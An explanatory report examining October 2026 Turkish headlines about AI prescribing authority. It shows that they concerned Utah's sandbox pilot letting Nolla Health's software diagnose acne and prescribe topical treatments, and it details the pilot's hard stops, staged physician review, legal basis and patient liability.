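# Did Turkey move to let AI examine patients and prescribe? The Utah pilot behind the October 2026 reports

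## What did Turkish media report, and did it concern Turkey?

In October 2026 several Turkish news sites reported that artificial intelligence (AI) would soon be allowed to examine patients and prescribe medicines. The reports concerned the US state of Utah, not Turkey. Utah had approved a one-year pilot in which software from the company Nolla Health assesses adults with mild or moderate acne and writes their first prescription, as Samanyolu Haber's *ABD'de yapay zekâya reçete yetkisi* (2026) explained. Searches of Turkish-language news up to early December 2026 found no similar plan in Turkey.

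### The headline of 8 October

Haberler's *Tıp dünyasında tarihi adım! Yapay zekaya muayene ve reçete yetkisi geliyor* (2026) went online at 01:24 on 8 October. The title translates as "A historic step in the world of medicine! Authority to examine and prescribe is coming for artificial intelligence." Son Dakika (2026), another news site, published the same headline and summary in the same second, with the next article number. The two are almost certainly one item on two sites rather than two separately checked reports.

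The headline does not name a country, so anyone who saw it alone, in a search result or a forwarded message, could not tell from it where the story took place. The summary beneath it opens with the words "in the US state of Utah", and both sites filed the item under *Dünya*, their world news section.

The wording makes the mistake easier. *Yetki* means authority or legal power, and Turkish editors use it for changes in Turkish health rules. Haberler's *Sağlıkta yeni dönem* (2026), from 29 August, had "medicine authority for family doctors" in its headline and covered a real Turkish measure. The health minister, Kemal Memişoğlu, had announced that family doctors could now prescribe leflunomide, a rheumatoid arthritis drug. *Geliyor*, "is coming", is just as familiar from domestic news. Two days after the Utah story, Cumhuriyet's *Raporlu ilaç kullanan hastalar için yeni düzenleme geliyor*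 (2026) used it for a planned Turkish rule on repeat medicines. A headline that combines the two terms without naming the place looks like notice of a new Turkish regulation.

The word *muayene*, the ordinary Turkish term for a medical examination, is a smaller problem. The summary uses the weaker verb *değerlendirmek*, "to assess". According to Samanyolu Haber, the patient enters health information and uploads photographs of their face from several angles, which is much less than most people expect from a medical examination.

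### How other outlets told the story

Euronews published the story first among the outlets compared here, on the evening of 7 October. *ABD'de yapay zeka, doktor muayenesi olmadan reçete yazmaya başladı* (2026) mentions the United States in its headline and Utah in its summary. According to the headline, AI "has begun" to prescribe without a doctor's examination, but according to the summary, it "will" do so. Samanyolu Haber reported that the pilot started on 5 October, but this does not show that any patient had received a prescription by 7 October.

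On 9 October the broadcaster TGRT Haber ran Murat Makas's *Yapay zeka resmen doktor oluyor* (2026), with a headline claiming that AI was "officially becoming a doctor" and would examine patients. The headline again named no country, but the summary gave the state, the company, the length of the pilot and a schedule of medical review. Haber's *Yapay zeka doktor oldu! ABD'de reçete dönemi başladı* (2026), whose title means "AI has become a doctor! The prescription era has begun in the US," followed a day later.

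| Outlet | October 2026 | Place in headline | Place in summary or opening | What the outlet reported there about doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euronews | 7 | United States | Utah | No doctor's examination |
| Haberler and Son Dakika | 8 | None | Utah | No doctor's approval |
| Samanyolu Haber | 8 | United States | Utah | Two doctors check every prescription in the first stage |
| Makas, for TGRT Haber | 9 | None | Utah | Doctors check the first 100 prescriptions in advance and the next 400 afterwards, week by week |
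| A Haber | 10 | United States | Utah | No doctor's approval or control |

All of these outlets gave the correct location somewhere on the page, and none wrote that Turkey had granted or proposed the authority, but none put Utah in the headline. *Utah'ta Yapay Zekâ Reçete Tartışması Büyüyor* (Kalaycı, 2026), a July article about an earlier Utah programme for renewing prescriptions, did begin its headline with the name of the state.

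A place name can also drop out after publication. The technology site DonanımHaber titled its page "World first: doctor's authority given to AI in the US", but supplied a different title for links on social media, *Doktor yetkisi verilen yapay zekâ hastaları inceleyip ilaç yazacak* ("AI with a doctor's authority will examine patients and prescribe medicine"). There, the United States appears only in the smaller description below the title.

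The reports differ more seriously about medical supervision than about place. A Haber said AI could now prescribe without any doctor's approval or control. This contradicts the schedule Makas reported, under which doctors see each of the first 100 prescriptions before the patient does. Samanyolu Haber added that doctors later review prescriptions after they are issued, and then review only samples, with the state agreeing in writing to each change. By this account, the AI always works under some medical control. Haberler's phrase, "without doctor approval", is accurate for the later stages but not the first. Euronews' phrase is accurate from the first day, because the reviewing doctors check the AI's decisions and do not examine the patient themselves.

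A Haber also quoted an unnamed "US official" who was proud to announce that Nolla had just received the first American approval for an AI to prescribe a patient's medicine from start to finish. The quotation reads more like a company announcing its own success than a regulator describing a decision, so it is not good evidence that the state was enthusiastic. Samanyolu Haber, a small outlet, had the most careful version of the story. It reported the limits on patients and medicines, the doubts among doctors, and that Utah's authorities insisted they had not given AI a general power to practise medicine.

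### The search for a Turkish plan

Four searches of Turkish-language news found no plan for AI to examine patients and prescribe in Turkey for October to early December 2026. They covered AI and prescribing authority, Ministry of Health rules, the minister's statements and bills in parliament. The searches did not directly check the Official Gazette, where Turkish laws and regulations appear, the ministry's website or parliament's database, so they could have missed a technical amendment that no journalist wrote about. Still, it seems unlikely that the Turkish press would run such headlines about a pilot for acne patients in Utah and overlook the same step at home.

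The plan for repeat medicines behind Cumhuriyet's headline came closest to a match. The reports describe a change in how often patients must return to a doctor, with no role for AI in the decision. A casual reader could easily have merged it with the item on Haberler, because it is a Turkish plan about prescriptions and reached the news two days later.

Other health measures reported around that time were less related to AI prescribing. On 17 October Memişoğlu announced new rules on the rights of patients and health workers, with preparations for electronic consent and a digital system for applications, according to Haber's *Sağlıkta yeni dönem* (2026). Two days earlier the doctors' union HEKİMSEN had visited parliament. Haberler's *HEKİMSEN TBMM'de hekimlerin haklarını ve Hekimlik Meslek Kanunu'nu görüştü* (2026) listed the agenda as doctors' housing and social facilities, malpractice, fire-resistant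 tree planting and a draft law on the medical profession. The draft is worth checking because a law on who may practise medicine is a natural place for a rule about AI, though nothing in the report of the meeting suggests that it contains one.

The searches returned only one governing-party bill in parliament, which Anadolu Ajansı's *AK Parti, enerji ve çalışma hayatına yönelik kanun teklifi hazırladı*, a state news agency report of 28 October, described as eleven articles on employment and renewable energy. In September, Fatih Dönmez, who chairs parliament's research commission on AI, proposed a national AI safety strategy and a Turkish AI agency. Both proposals concern AI in general. He wanted stronger supervision rather than a brake on development, as Son Dakika's *'Yapay zeka durdurulsun' tartışmalarına TBMM Yapay Zeka Komisyonu Başkanı Dönmez de dahil* (2026) reported.

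The minister's most recent remarks suggest that AI would not make decisions alone. In a speech on 26 November, reported in Anadolu Ajansı's *Bakan Memişoğlu*, Memişoğlu said that a system for reading mammograms draws the doctor's attention to suspicious areas and that the doctor makes the final assessment. The next day's press again exaggerated. Kocabıyık (2026), in *Sağlıkta yapay zekâ devrimi*, a report on the same conference for the newspaper Türkiye, had "diagnosis in one click" in the headline, but the minister had described one-click access for doctors to the patient's medical history.

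### What examining and prescribing involve

A doctor examines a patient to find out what is wrong and what else about the patient matters for treatment. The examination normally starts with the history: the complaint, when it began, earlier illnesses, current medicines, allergies and a possible pregnancy. The doctor then looks, feels, listens and measures, and orders tests if the findings leave doubt. To reach a diagnosis, the doctor often has to rule out something more dangerous that looks similar. Doctors diagnose acne mostly by looking at the skin, but rosacea, infected hair follicles and rashes from other medicines can resemble it.

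The prescriber then decides whether the patient needs any medicine and, if so, chooses the medicine, strength, dose and duration, taking the patient's history into account. A cream that suits one patient may be wrong for another who is pregnant. The signed prescription allows a pharmacist to supply a medicine that they could not supply without it.

Doctors can examine patients and prescribe without being in the same room. Memişoğlu said in an October interview that elderly people in Turkey can already be examined and get prescriptions remotely, according to Sputnik Türkiye's *Raporlu ilaçlarda önemli değişiklik* (2026). The Utah pilot is new in letting software make the decision.

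Legislators reserve these acts for licensed people partly because patients usually cannot judge the quality of the decision themselves. A wrong diagnosis may come with a confident explanation, and the harm may appear only months later, when a missed disease has advanced. Some of the harm also falls on others, as when careless use of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria. A licence requires training and examinations before someone sees their first patient. It also ties every decision to a person whom a professional board can suspend and a court can hold liable.

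Turkish rules also allow some doctors to prescribe medicines that others cannot, which is why leflunomide was in the news in August. Sputnik Türkiye quoted Memişoğlu as saying that family doctors could now prescribe 1,859 more medicines than before.

Developers can test a program before release, perhaps more thoroughly than any board tests a doctor. But a program has no career to lose and no assets to pay damages from, so someone else has to answer for its mistakes. Samanyolu Haber listed, among the disputes over the Utah pilot, whether the developer, the health care provider or the regulator is responsible if the AI gets a diagnosis or a treatment wrong.

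### First prescriptions and refills

An initial prescription is a first order for a medicine, and it requires someone or something to assess the patient and choose the treatment. A refill, or renewal, is a further supply of a medicine that a licensed clinician has already prescribed, at the same dose.

The Turkish plan of October 2026 is an example of the second. Many patients with chronic illnesses in Turkey hold a medicine report, a document in which a specialist certifies that they need a particular drug for a set period. They currently have to go back for new prescriptions while the report is valid, every three months according to Cumhuriyet. Under the plan, they would collect the medicine from the pharmacy in monthly amounts until the report expires or a doctor changes the treatment. Memişoğlu gave the example of a patient with a six-month report, who would not need a second visit just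 to have the same drug prescribed again. The Ministry of Labour and Social Security was preparing the change, and Sputnik Türkiye noted that it was not yet in force. Turkey's digital health system receives an average of 2.1 million prescriptions a day, according to the minister's figures in Anadolu Ajansı's report.

Under the Turkish plan, the specialist who examined the patient and wrote the report still makes the medical judgement. A refill also requires some judgement, because someone should notice if the patient has developed side effects, started another medicine that interacts with the first, or recovered and no longer needs it. But the range of possible errors is narrower than with an initial prescription, because a clinician has already settled the diagnosis and the patient has already taken the drug.

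Utah already had a programme in which AI renewed prescriptions, and Kalaycı reported in July that even this had started a large argument over whether AI may take on tasks reserved for doctors. The October reports were news because, in the acne pilot, AI also diagnoses the patient and decides which medicine, if any, to start.

### What a regulatory sandbox is

Utah allowed this through a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which a regulator relaxes named rules for one company, for a limited time and under supervision. Financial authorities have used sandboxes to let new firms try out products on a small number of real customers before meeting every requirement. If the rules forbid software to prescribe, nobody can collect evidence on how well it prescribes in ordinary use, and without that evidence legislators have little basis for changing the rules. According to Samanyolu Haber, Utah's officials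 said they wanted real-life data on safety and effectiveness from a controlled setting.

Patients in a medical sandbox carry the risk while the evidence is still coming in, so their safety depends on how tightly the regulator draws the limits and how closely it watches. Unlike a change in the law, a sandbox permission leaves the general rule in place for everyone else and expires on a fixed date unless the regulator renews it. DonanımHaber's "doctor's authority" is therefore the wrong description even for Utah. The permission there covers one company's system, one group of patients and a short list of acne medicines, and the state can withdraw it before the year ends.

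## What may the AI do in the Utah acne pilot?

Nolla's software may assess adults in Utah, grade their facial acne and choose from a short list of topical medicines. It may not treat severe acne or prescribe pills. How closely doctors check its choices depends on the pilot's stage.

### The company and the agreement

Luis Wenus, Luis Ruben Soenksen and Sean Geiger launched Nolla Health in Norway in 2024, according to BeautyMatter's *Nolla Health Skin Health Platform Backed by $4.5 Million Seed Funding* (2025). The company treated more than 50,000 patients there in six months, as Ostertag reported in *Nolla Health Gets $4.5M To Bring AI-Powered Dermatology Care Model to US* (2025), and then set up its American headquarters in New York. Its first US product was an acne app for more than 40 states, with clinicians supervising the treatment. Nolla Health (2025) advertised the app in a press release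 as a way to avoid a dermatologist's waiting list.

The Utah pilot operates under a separate contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*. The parties are Magic Health, Inc. and its subsidiary Magic Health Services, LLC, which trade as Nolla Health; the Office of AI Policy, which runs the state's regulatory sandbox; and the Division of Professional Licensing, which administers the licensing laws for doctors and other professions. Utah calls this kind of contract a regulatory mitigation agreement. It sets out which state rule the regulators relax for a company, on what conditions and for how long.

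Schedule B of the agreement contains Nolla's final proposal and safety protocol. The company must follow that protocol and may not use the permission for any service outside it. Changing the protocol takes a written amendment signed by all parties, so Nolla cannot add a medicine or lower the age limit simply by updating its app. The company is already considering two expansions that the present pilot does not allow. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical advisor, hopes the program will one day treat patients from the age of 13, and he said Nolla was also exploring birth control, according to *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, a report by the Salt Lake City broadcaster KSL.

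The agreement also bars Nolla from selling or leasing health information or other user data, though the company may share what a pharmacy or a treating doctor needs. If Nolla advertises a specific product to a patient in Utah, it must label the advertisement and disclose any business tie behind it.

Nolla may state publicly that it has the agreement, but it may not imply that Utah endorses its technology. The agreement is expressly not an "endorsement or approval" by the state. The unnamed official in A Haber's report, who celebrated the first American "approval" of its kind, used a word that the state rejects.

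### When the pilot started

Under the agreement, the twelve-month term begins on the day Nolla makes the technology available to customers and notifies the office in writing, not on the day of signing. KSL reported that the pilot began on Monday, 5 October 2026. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), an article for cancer specialists, placed the launch in September but gave 5 October 2027 as the end date. A twelve-month term with that end date must have started in October, so KSL's date is more likely.

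KSL also wrote on 6 October that AI was "now prescribing" for some patients in Utah, but it did not say how many or describe any of them.

### A patient with moderate acne

Utah classifies the acne program as a care pathway pilot, in which AI assesses a patient and recommends treatment for a narrow set of conditions. In the state's refill pilots, a clinician has already chosen the medicine.

Leah is 27, lives in Salt Lake City and has had moderate acne for two years. She has no other illness and takes no medicines. She downloads the Nolla Derm app, verifies her identity, gives informed consent and fills in a questionnaire. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) quotes a company blog post that lists these steps. The questionnaire covers her medical history and, according to KSL, her family's. She then scans her face from five angles.

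The software identifies the acne, rates how oily the skin is and calculates a severity score, according to TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026), which drew on a Bloomberg report. It relies only on the patient's answers and the images. A dermatologist could also press on a lump to feel how deep it goes, or ask to see the patient's back.

### The severity score and the cut-off of 3.5

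The state set the upper limit for the pilot on the Investigator Global Assessment, a scale that dermatologists use in drug trials and in practice. The doctor looks at the whole face and picks the description that fits it best, without counting every spot. The usual version for acne has five grades:

| Grade | Meaning | Typical appearance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Clear | No spots |
| 1 | Almost clear | A few blackheads or whiteheads, at most one small inflamed spot |
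| 2 | Mild | Some blackheads or whiteheads and a few inflamed spots, no nodules |
| 3 | Moderate | Many blackheads or whiteheads, some inflamed spots, at most one small nodule |
| 4 | Severe | Many inflamed spots and a few nodules |

A nodule is a solid, often painful lump that sits deeper in the skin than an ordinary spot and is more likely to leave a scar. This is one reason doctors often treat severe acne with pills, which the AI is not allowed to prescribe.

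The AI must not prescribe for patients with a score above 3.5, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Doctors normally give whole grades, and with whole grades the rule would exclude only grade 4. The half point suggests that Nolla's software produces decimals, which fits TechSpot's description of a numerical score between clear skin and severe acne. The state has not explained how the app's score corresponds to a doctor's grade. If the two match, the cut-off lies halfway between moderate and severe. Leah's score is 3.1, so she can continue, as could a patient with exactly 3.5.

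### The exclusion checks

The software next checks for hard stops. A hard stop is a fixed rule that blocks the AI from prescribing, or sends the case to a doctor, when a listed condition is present. The office named these examples for the acne pilot:

- age under 18
- severe acne, or acne with nodules and cysts
- pregnancy or breastfeeding
- a known contraindication, which is a medical reason against using a particular medicine
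- impaired organs, for example a liver or kidneys that work poorly

In all of Utah's prescribing pilots, the software must hand the case over to a human if the condition seems to be getting worse, if the patient's identity or records do not match, or if any other safety concern arises. Patients can also ask for a human without giving a reason.

The state requires rules of this kind to be deterministic, meaning the same facts always lead to the same result. The AI cannot decide that a 17-year-old is mature enough for an exception. But the rule can still give the wrong result if the information it uses is wrong. Patients report whether they are pregnant, and the AI scores severity from the images. If the AI scores a severe case at 3.3, the rule will let the patient through. A doctor who reviews the images may notice that error. A false answer about pregnancy is harder to catch because the reviewer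 may have nothing to compare it with.

Leah meets none of these conditions and moves on to treatment.

### Which medicines the AI may choose

TechSpot reported that Nolla's formulary, the list of medicines its pilot may prescribe, contains eight medicines, all topical (applied to the skin). The office's three examples were tretinoin, a relative of vitamin A that keeps pores from clogging; clindamycin, an antibiotic; and azelaic acid, which works against both bacteria and inflammation.

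The office also listed what the AI must not order:

- oral medicines that act on the whole body, such as antibiotic tablets
- oral hormonal therapy, such as birth control pills taken for acne
- isotretinoin, formerly sold in the United States as Accutane, which can cause severe birth defects
- controlled substances, meaning drugs under special legal control because people may misuse them or become dependent

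The ban on controlled substances applies to every prescribing pilot in Utah's sandbox, but it makes little difference here because ordinary acne treatment doesn't use them. The ban on isotretinoin and other pills matters much more, because it stops the AI from prescribing the main treatments for severe acne and the ones with the most serious side effects. Fadul told KSL that his team handles medicines that aren't topical, so patients can still get these drugs from a person.

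Wenus, now Nolla's chief executive, said that the eight medicines cause nothing worse than local irritation or dryness, according to TechSpot. That is broadly true, but there are exceptions. For example, the US labels of clindamycin skin products warn against their use in people who have had ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, because a little of the drug enters the body. The hard stop for known contraindications applies to these patients.

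Within the formulary, the AI uses the severity score and medical history to choose a treatment. The company told ASCO AI in Oncology that the system can select only from preapproved treatment pathways. The software therefore has less freedom than the word "prescribe" suggests, and it cannot invent a combination of drugs or order something unusual because a patient asks for it. Its main opportunity for error comes earlier, when it decides what the images show. If it mistakes rosacea for acne, for example, it will select the wrong treatment.

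For Leah the app proposes tretinoin cream. According to the company's blog post, the whole process takes about 10 to 15 minutes.

### Review, pharmacy and follow-up

If Leah is among the first patients, those minutes do not include the wait for the doctors. Two physicians with a Utah licence must both review and approve her prescription before it goes to a pharmacy.

The office describes the two doctors as "independent", and the company said they "independently review" each prescription. This may mean only that they judge separately from each other, not that they have no ties to Nolla. Fadul, a company adviser, is on the physician team that oversees the pilot, according to ASCO AI in Oncology.

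The pharmacy receives each prescription under the name and licence of a doctor, the prescriber of record. The prescription also carries that doctor's National Provider Identifier, the number that identifies US health care providers. The AI holds no licence. According to KSL, Leah can have the prescription sent to a local pharmacy or directly to herself.

She then answers a check-in every week. If the cream works, she keeps using it, and if not, the app passes her to one of Nolla's clinicians. The pilot also covers refills of medicines started under it. Leah can ask for a free telehealth consultation with a doctor at any time of day.

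The subscription costs the patient $4.99 a month, which the company called a discounted rate. ABC News quoted the company's promise to "prescribe effective acne treatment from $4.99 a month", but neither ABC News nor KSL reported whether that price includes the medicine. For an uninsured patient, a tube of cream could easily cost more than the subscription.

### A patient who meets a hard stop

Nora, also invented, is 31, has mild acne and is breastfeeding a three-month-old. She goes through the same steps as Leah and scores 2 for severity, well below the cut-off. She reports in the questionnaire that she is breastfeeding.

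The AI may not prescribe for Nora, however mild her acne or safe a particular cream. The system either blocks the prescription or escalates her case to a human doctor. The doctor can ask about her baby and her skin, then choose a treatment under the ordinary rules of medical practice. Doctors do prescribe some acne creams to breastfeeding women, and azelaic acid is a common choice. Nora may therefore end up with a medicine from the AI's own list, but the hard stop means a person must make that decision.

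Utah requires participants to treat handing a case to a doctor as the tool working correctly, and the office writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by handing over fewer cases. This is a sensible precaution, because a company that charges $4.99 a month has a reason to keep cases away from doctors, whose time costs far more.

If the software instead overlooked Nora's answer and proposed tretinoin, that would be a missed hard stop, meaning the AI prescribed despite a listed condition. In the first stage, the two doctors should catch the mistake before the pharmacy receives anything. Nora would not be harmed, but the mistake would still count against Nolla when it asks to move to the next stage.

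### The three stages

The pilot begins with full medical review and loosens it in two steps. The table combines the office's published rules with the sizes and minimum lengths reported in the press, which come from the company.

| Stage | Prescriptions | Minimum length | When doctors review | What they review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Four weeks | Before the pharmacy receives the prescription | All, by two doctors |
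| 2 | Next 400 | Eight weeks | Afterwards, at least once a week | All |
| 3 | The remainder | None reported | Afterwards, once a month | A sample of at least 10%, and every adverse event or clinical disagreement |

The reports disagree about the size of the second stage. TechSpot reported 400 patients and Makas, in the Turkish coverage, reported 400 prescriptions, while ABC News reported up to 500 patients and KSL about 500 more. Most likely, 500 is a running total that includes the first 100. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, wrote that the second stage covers "the first 500 prescriptions", which fits this explanation. Some outlets counted patients and others counted prescriptions, a difference that is small at first but grows once patients return for refills.

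ASCO AI in Oncology described a different schedule, with one doctor in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and weekly samples in the third. The version in the table is more reliable because the state's account and the company's blog post agree with each other and contradict ASCO AI in Oncology on all three points.

To advance past the first stage, Nolla must do more than reach 100 prescriptions. The reviewing doctors must accept at least 95% of the AI's decisions (the agreement rate), and there must be no missed hard stops. The company also said that no patient may suffer serious harm during treatment and that the state must approve the move in writing. The doctors can reject up to five of 100 prescriptions without the rate falling below 95%. How much this rate shows about safety depends on how the doctors reach their verdicts and which mistakes they can see.

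The office wrote that a pilot can apply for the second stage only after "hundreds of cases", but Nolla's first stage has only 100. The office may have been describing care pathway pilots in general, or it may count cases that the AI assessed without issuing a prescription. If neither is true, Nolla's threshold is lower than the one the state described publicly.

### When "without a doctor" becomes true

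Euronews' headline and the phrase "without a doctor's visit" are both accurate from the first day, because no doctor examines the patient unless the AI escalates the case or the patient asks.

TechSpot made the same mistake as A Haber when its headline described the AI as prescribing "without direct human oversight". The AI prescribes without a doctor's prior approval only in the second stage. Leah's prescription would then go straight to the pharmacy, and she could be using the cream for several days before a doctor looks at her case.

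In the third stage, most patients may never have a doctor look at their case. If the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month and nothing goes wrong, doctors have to check only 100 of them. The other 900 patients would still have a doctor's name on their prescription and could ask to speak to a doctor, but no doctor would have considered whether the treatment was right for them.

In its general answer on diagnosis, the office promises that where a pilot includes diagnostic support, a clinician reviews the work "before it changes anyone's care". In the acne pilot, that is true only of the first stage. The office adds that pilots move beyond this supervised arrangement as evidence accumulates, but a patient who read only the promise would expect more protection than the later stages give.

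### Reports and failures

Nolla must send the state a safety summary every month and a longer report every quarter. They cover the agreement rate, the hard stops, the number of escalations and user complaints. Zach Boyd, who directs the Office of AI Policy, told KSL that the monthly reports include the number of patients and any outcomes the company has observed. Because much of this information comes from Nolla, the state also has outside auditors and academic health organisations examine decision logs with patients' identities removed and test whether the hard stops work.

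The company must report any severe adverse event, data breach or critical system failure within 24 hours. The AI must immediately stop prescribing on its own, and the whole platform returns to full review by doctors. In the third stage, Nolla would go from checking one prescription in ten back to checking every one. The published answers do not set out what the company would have to show before it could loosen the review again.

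The 24-hour rule suits sudden, visible harm, such as a violent allergic reaction, but is less useful for mistakes with less obvious effects. If the AI mistook rosacea for acne, the patient would probably notice only that the cream stung and did not help. The weekly check-in is more likely to reveal that mistake.

### What has happened since October

With the minimum stage lengths counted from 5 October, the second stage could not have begun before 2 November, and the third cannot begin before 28 December. So if Nolla and the state kept to the schedule, doctors were still reviewing every prescription in early December 2026, either before or after it went out.

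Searches up to that time found no published number of patients and no announcement that Nolla had reached the second stage. The latest coverage found was Vohnoutka (2026), *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State*, published by the health news service HealthDay on 4 November. Its summary line describes Utah as the first state to let an app "send prescriptions straight to pharmacies". Under the schedule, this could have begun no more than two days earlier. The line describes what Utah allows and is not evidence that the first 100 cases were complete.

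According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, companies in the sandbox send the state quarterly data reports, and the state expects a public report or announcement with each one. The public version should give at least the pilot's current phase and the dates it moved between phases. If the office counts quarters from the launch, the first one ends in early January 2027.

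## How can a state let software prescribe?

Each U.S. state licenses its own doctors and decides which acts require a license. Utah could therefore relax its own rules to let software do part of a doctor's work without asking Congress. But the Associated Press (2026) noted in July that both state and federal law limit prescribing to licensed medical professionals. Utah can't change federal law, so the pilot's position under it is less certain.

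### The 2024 act and its amendment

State practice acts define the practice of medicine and penalise people who do it without a licence. Most are based on the assumption that a human issues the prescription, according to *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, a briefing by the law firm Quarles. A company whose software diagnosed patients and chose their medicines would normally risk breaking these rules. Zach Boyd, director of Utah's Office of AI Policy, cited the state's "scope of practice" and "professional practice laws" when he explained to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) how Utah came to authorise AI prescription refills.

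Utah's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (SB 149, 2024) provides the legal basis for relaxing these rules. The act created the office and a "learning laboratory", the statute's name for the sandbox, to study AI and recommend changes to the law. The office's early agreements covered a mental health app that schools can offer teenagers and a tool that helps diagnose dental conditions, according to Polsinelli's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*.

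To enter the sandbox, a company must show that it has the technical ability and money to run its test, that it has a plan to monitor the risks, and that the test is small enough for those risks. It must also show potential consumer benefits that "may outweigh" the risks of relaxed enforcement, which is less demanding than proving safety.

The office can grant relief only if the head of the agency that regulates the profession also signs. For doctors, that is the director of the Division of Professional Licensing. This check is weaker than it sounds, because the office and the Division both belong to the Utah Department of Commerce. The Medical Licensing Board, which includes practising doctors, serves only "in an advisory capacity", according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), a letter to the board from the directors of the office and the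 Division.

The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), in force since 6 May, revised the system. The 2024 text defined regulatory mitigation as restitution to users, time to correct violations, lower fines and "other terms" suited to the technology. The new text expressly allows an agreement to permit the use of AI "despite a law or rule" that might impede it. Nolla's agreement cites the amended sections, so it has a clearer legal basis than the first prescribing agreement, signed in October 2025.

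An agreement can initially run for up to twelve months. The 2024 act allowed one extension of a year, and the amendment allows two. If Nolla's term began on 5 October 2026, the company must ask for its first extension by 5 September 2027, and the pilot could continue until October 2029. The Legislature or the licensing regulator would have to change the underlying rule to make the arrangement permanent.

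The office may also end an agreement at any time and for any reason. A doctor can normally demand a hearing before losing a licence, but a company in the sandbox has no property right or licence to defend.

### How the office vets a proposal

The process starts with an informal conversation and a proposal of two to ten pages, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The company describes the product, its users and the regulatory relief it wants. Staff score the proposal against a published rubric, look at what the AI would do in diagnosis or treatment, and identify the main clinical risks.

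A company that gets past this first review writes an extended proposal, typically 20 to 50 pages, covering the product's clinical scope, its technical design and the plans for introducing and monitoring it. Office staff read the proposal first, then send it to outside clinicians, who assess whether the treatment is appropriate, how strong the evidence is and whether the safeguards are adequate. The reviewers include current or former practising specialists and members of the office's advisory network of clinical leaders.

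The proposal then goes to an AI working group that the Medical Licensing Board set up in 2026. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) had complained in April that it learned of the first prescribing pilot only after launch. The working group's members can comment before a pilot begins, but they still cannot block one.

The company then has to revise its proposal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says revisions usually cover which patients are eligible, what limits apply to the AI's decisions, how patients reach emergency care and which drugs are on the formulary. It expects most applicants to need several rounds.

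Before signing, the office also wants to try the product, preferably in a test version that its reviewers can use at their own pace and "red-team" (deliberately try to make fail). The company hands over its own test cases, customer terms, privacy policy and insurance policy. The two sides then negotiate the agreement, including Schedule A, which sets out the relief. The office publishes the non-confidential parts of the company's proposal with the agreement.

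The review is substantial but has gaps. The office does not require every safeguard in the rubric to be in place at approval and generally accepts "concrete commitments" to add some later. It also announced that, "moving forward", approved third-party evaluators would vet new proposals on clinical and technical grounds, which suggests that Nolla's proposal did not go through this extra check.

In April, Eric Bressman, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Leonard Davis Institute, made a broader criticism in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026). He wrote that under the emerging approach, companies define their own benchmarks, persuade regulators to accept them and study performance after deployment. The office says applicants may propose benchmarks, but the office and the professional regulator must approve them with advice from clinicians. Companies therefore do not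 decide alone, but they keep the advantage of writing the first draft, since reviewers then discuss the company's numbers instead of setting their own.

### The rules that Utah stops enforcing

The earliest prescribing agreement grants relief to Doctronic, a company whose chatbot renews existing prescriptions. All parties have signed the agreement, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), despite the word "draft" in its title. It allows Doctronic to use its AI to authorise renewals to a pharmacist. The Division promises not to take action under the rules against unlicensed practice as long as the company keeps to the terms.

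The contract also relaxes parts of Utah's telehealth law. For example, Doctronic's AI does not have to create and keep the patient records that the law requires of telehealth providers. Under another clause, the Division will not pursue a doctor for unlawful or unprofessional conduct over a renewal if the doctor's part in it consists "solely" of being the named prescriber and the doctor has no direct contact with the patient or another health care provider.

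Nolla's agreement uses the same general method, but the details may differ because it has its own Schedule A, for a service that diagnoses patients and starts treatment. According to the office, all such agreements apply only to the state's administrative enforcement. *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, the law firm Sheppard Mullin's analysis of the Doctronic pilot, described these agreements as temporary waivers or adaptations of laws on licensing, scope of practice and telehealth.

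Nolla must still obey privacy law, consumer law and every other state or federal rule that the agreement does not expressly change. If Nolla breaks the agreement, the office can remove it from the sandbox immediately, and the company then faces the ordinary civil and criminal penalties.

### Who prescribes, in law?

Utah has not given the software the kind of legal authority (*yetki*) that the Turkish headlines announced. The office wrote that an agreement "does not license AI companies to practice a regulated profession". When the pilot started, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) described it to American hospital managers as AI prescribing "under physician oversight".

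Officially, the prescriber of record is the one who prescribes. This is nearly true in the first stage of the acne pilot, when doctors approve each prescription in advance, but not in the later stages.

The office's legal theory, given in its answers on refills, is that a physician approves each order "either directly or through the protocol" that physicians set for the AI. Similarly, a doctor can use a standing order to authorise nurses in advance to vaccinate everyone who meets certain criteria, and this does not make the nurses doctors.

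The comparison is imperfect because a nurse, unlike the software, holds a licence, and deciding who qualifies for a vaccine usually takes less judgement than diagnosing a skin condition from photographs. More importantly, the state would have little reason to suspend its rules on unlicensed practice if the doctor made every prescribing decision. Doctronic needed the suspension because its software would do something that Utah law reserves for licensed people.

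So "authority" is legally inaccurate, but it is less misleading about how the later stages work in practice, when the software decides and a doctor's licence makes the prescription valid.

### When a patient is harmed

Suppose Leah, the invented patient with moderate acne, receives her cream in the third stage and has a serious skin reaction, and no doctor reviewed her case because it was not in the monthly sample. She can still sue. When the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy authorised another refill pilot, it wrote that the state waives certain enforcement actions but does not waive "any liability or legal remedies" for a harmed patient.

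Nolla's contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also bars the company from using its user terms to exclude or limit its liability for "physical, medical, or legal harm" resulting from the AI's outputs. Nolla had to submit those terms for review before launch. In its public answers, the office describes this only as a ban on "broadly" disclaiming liability, so the contract protects patients more than the public description suggests.

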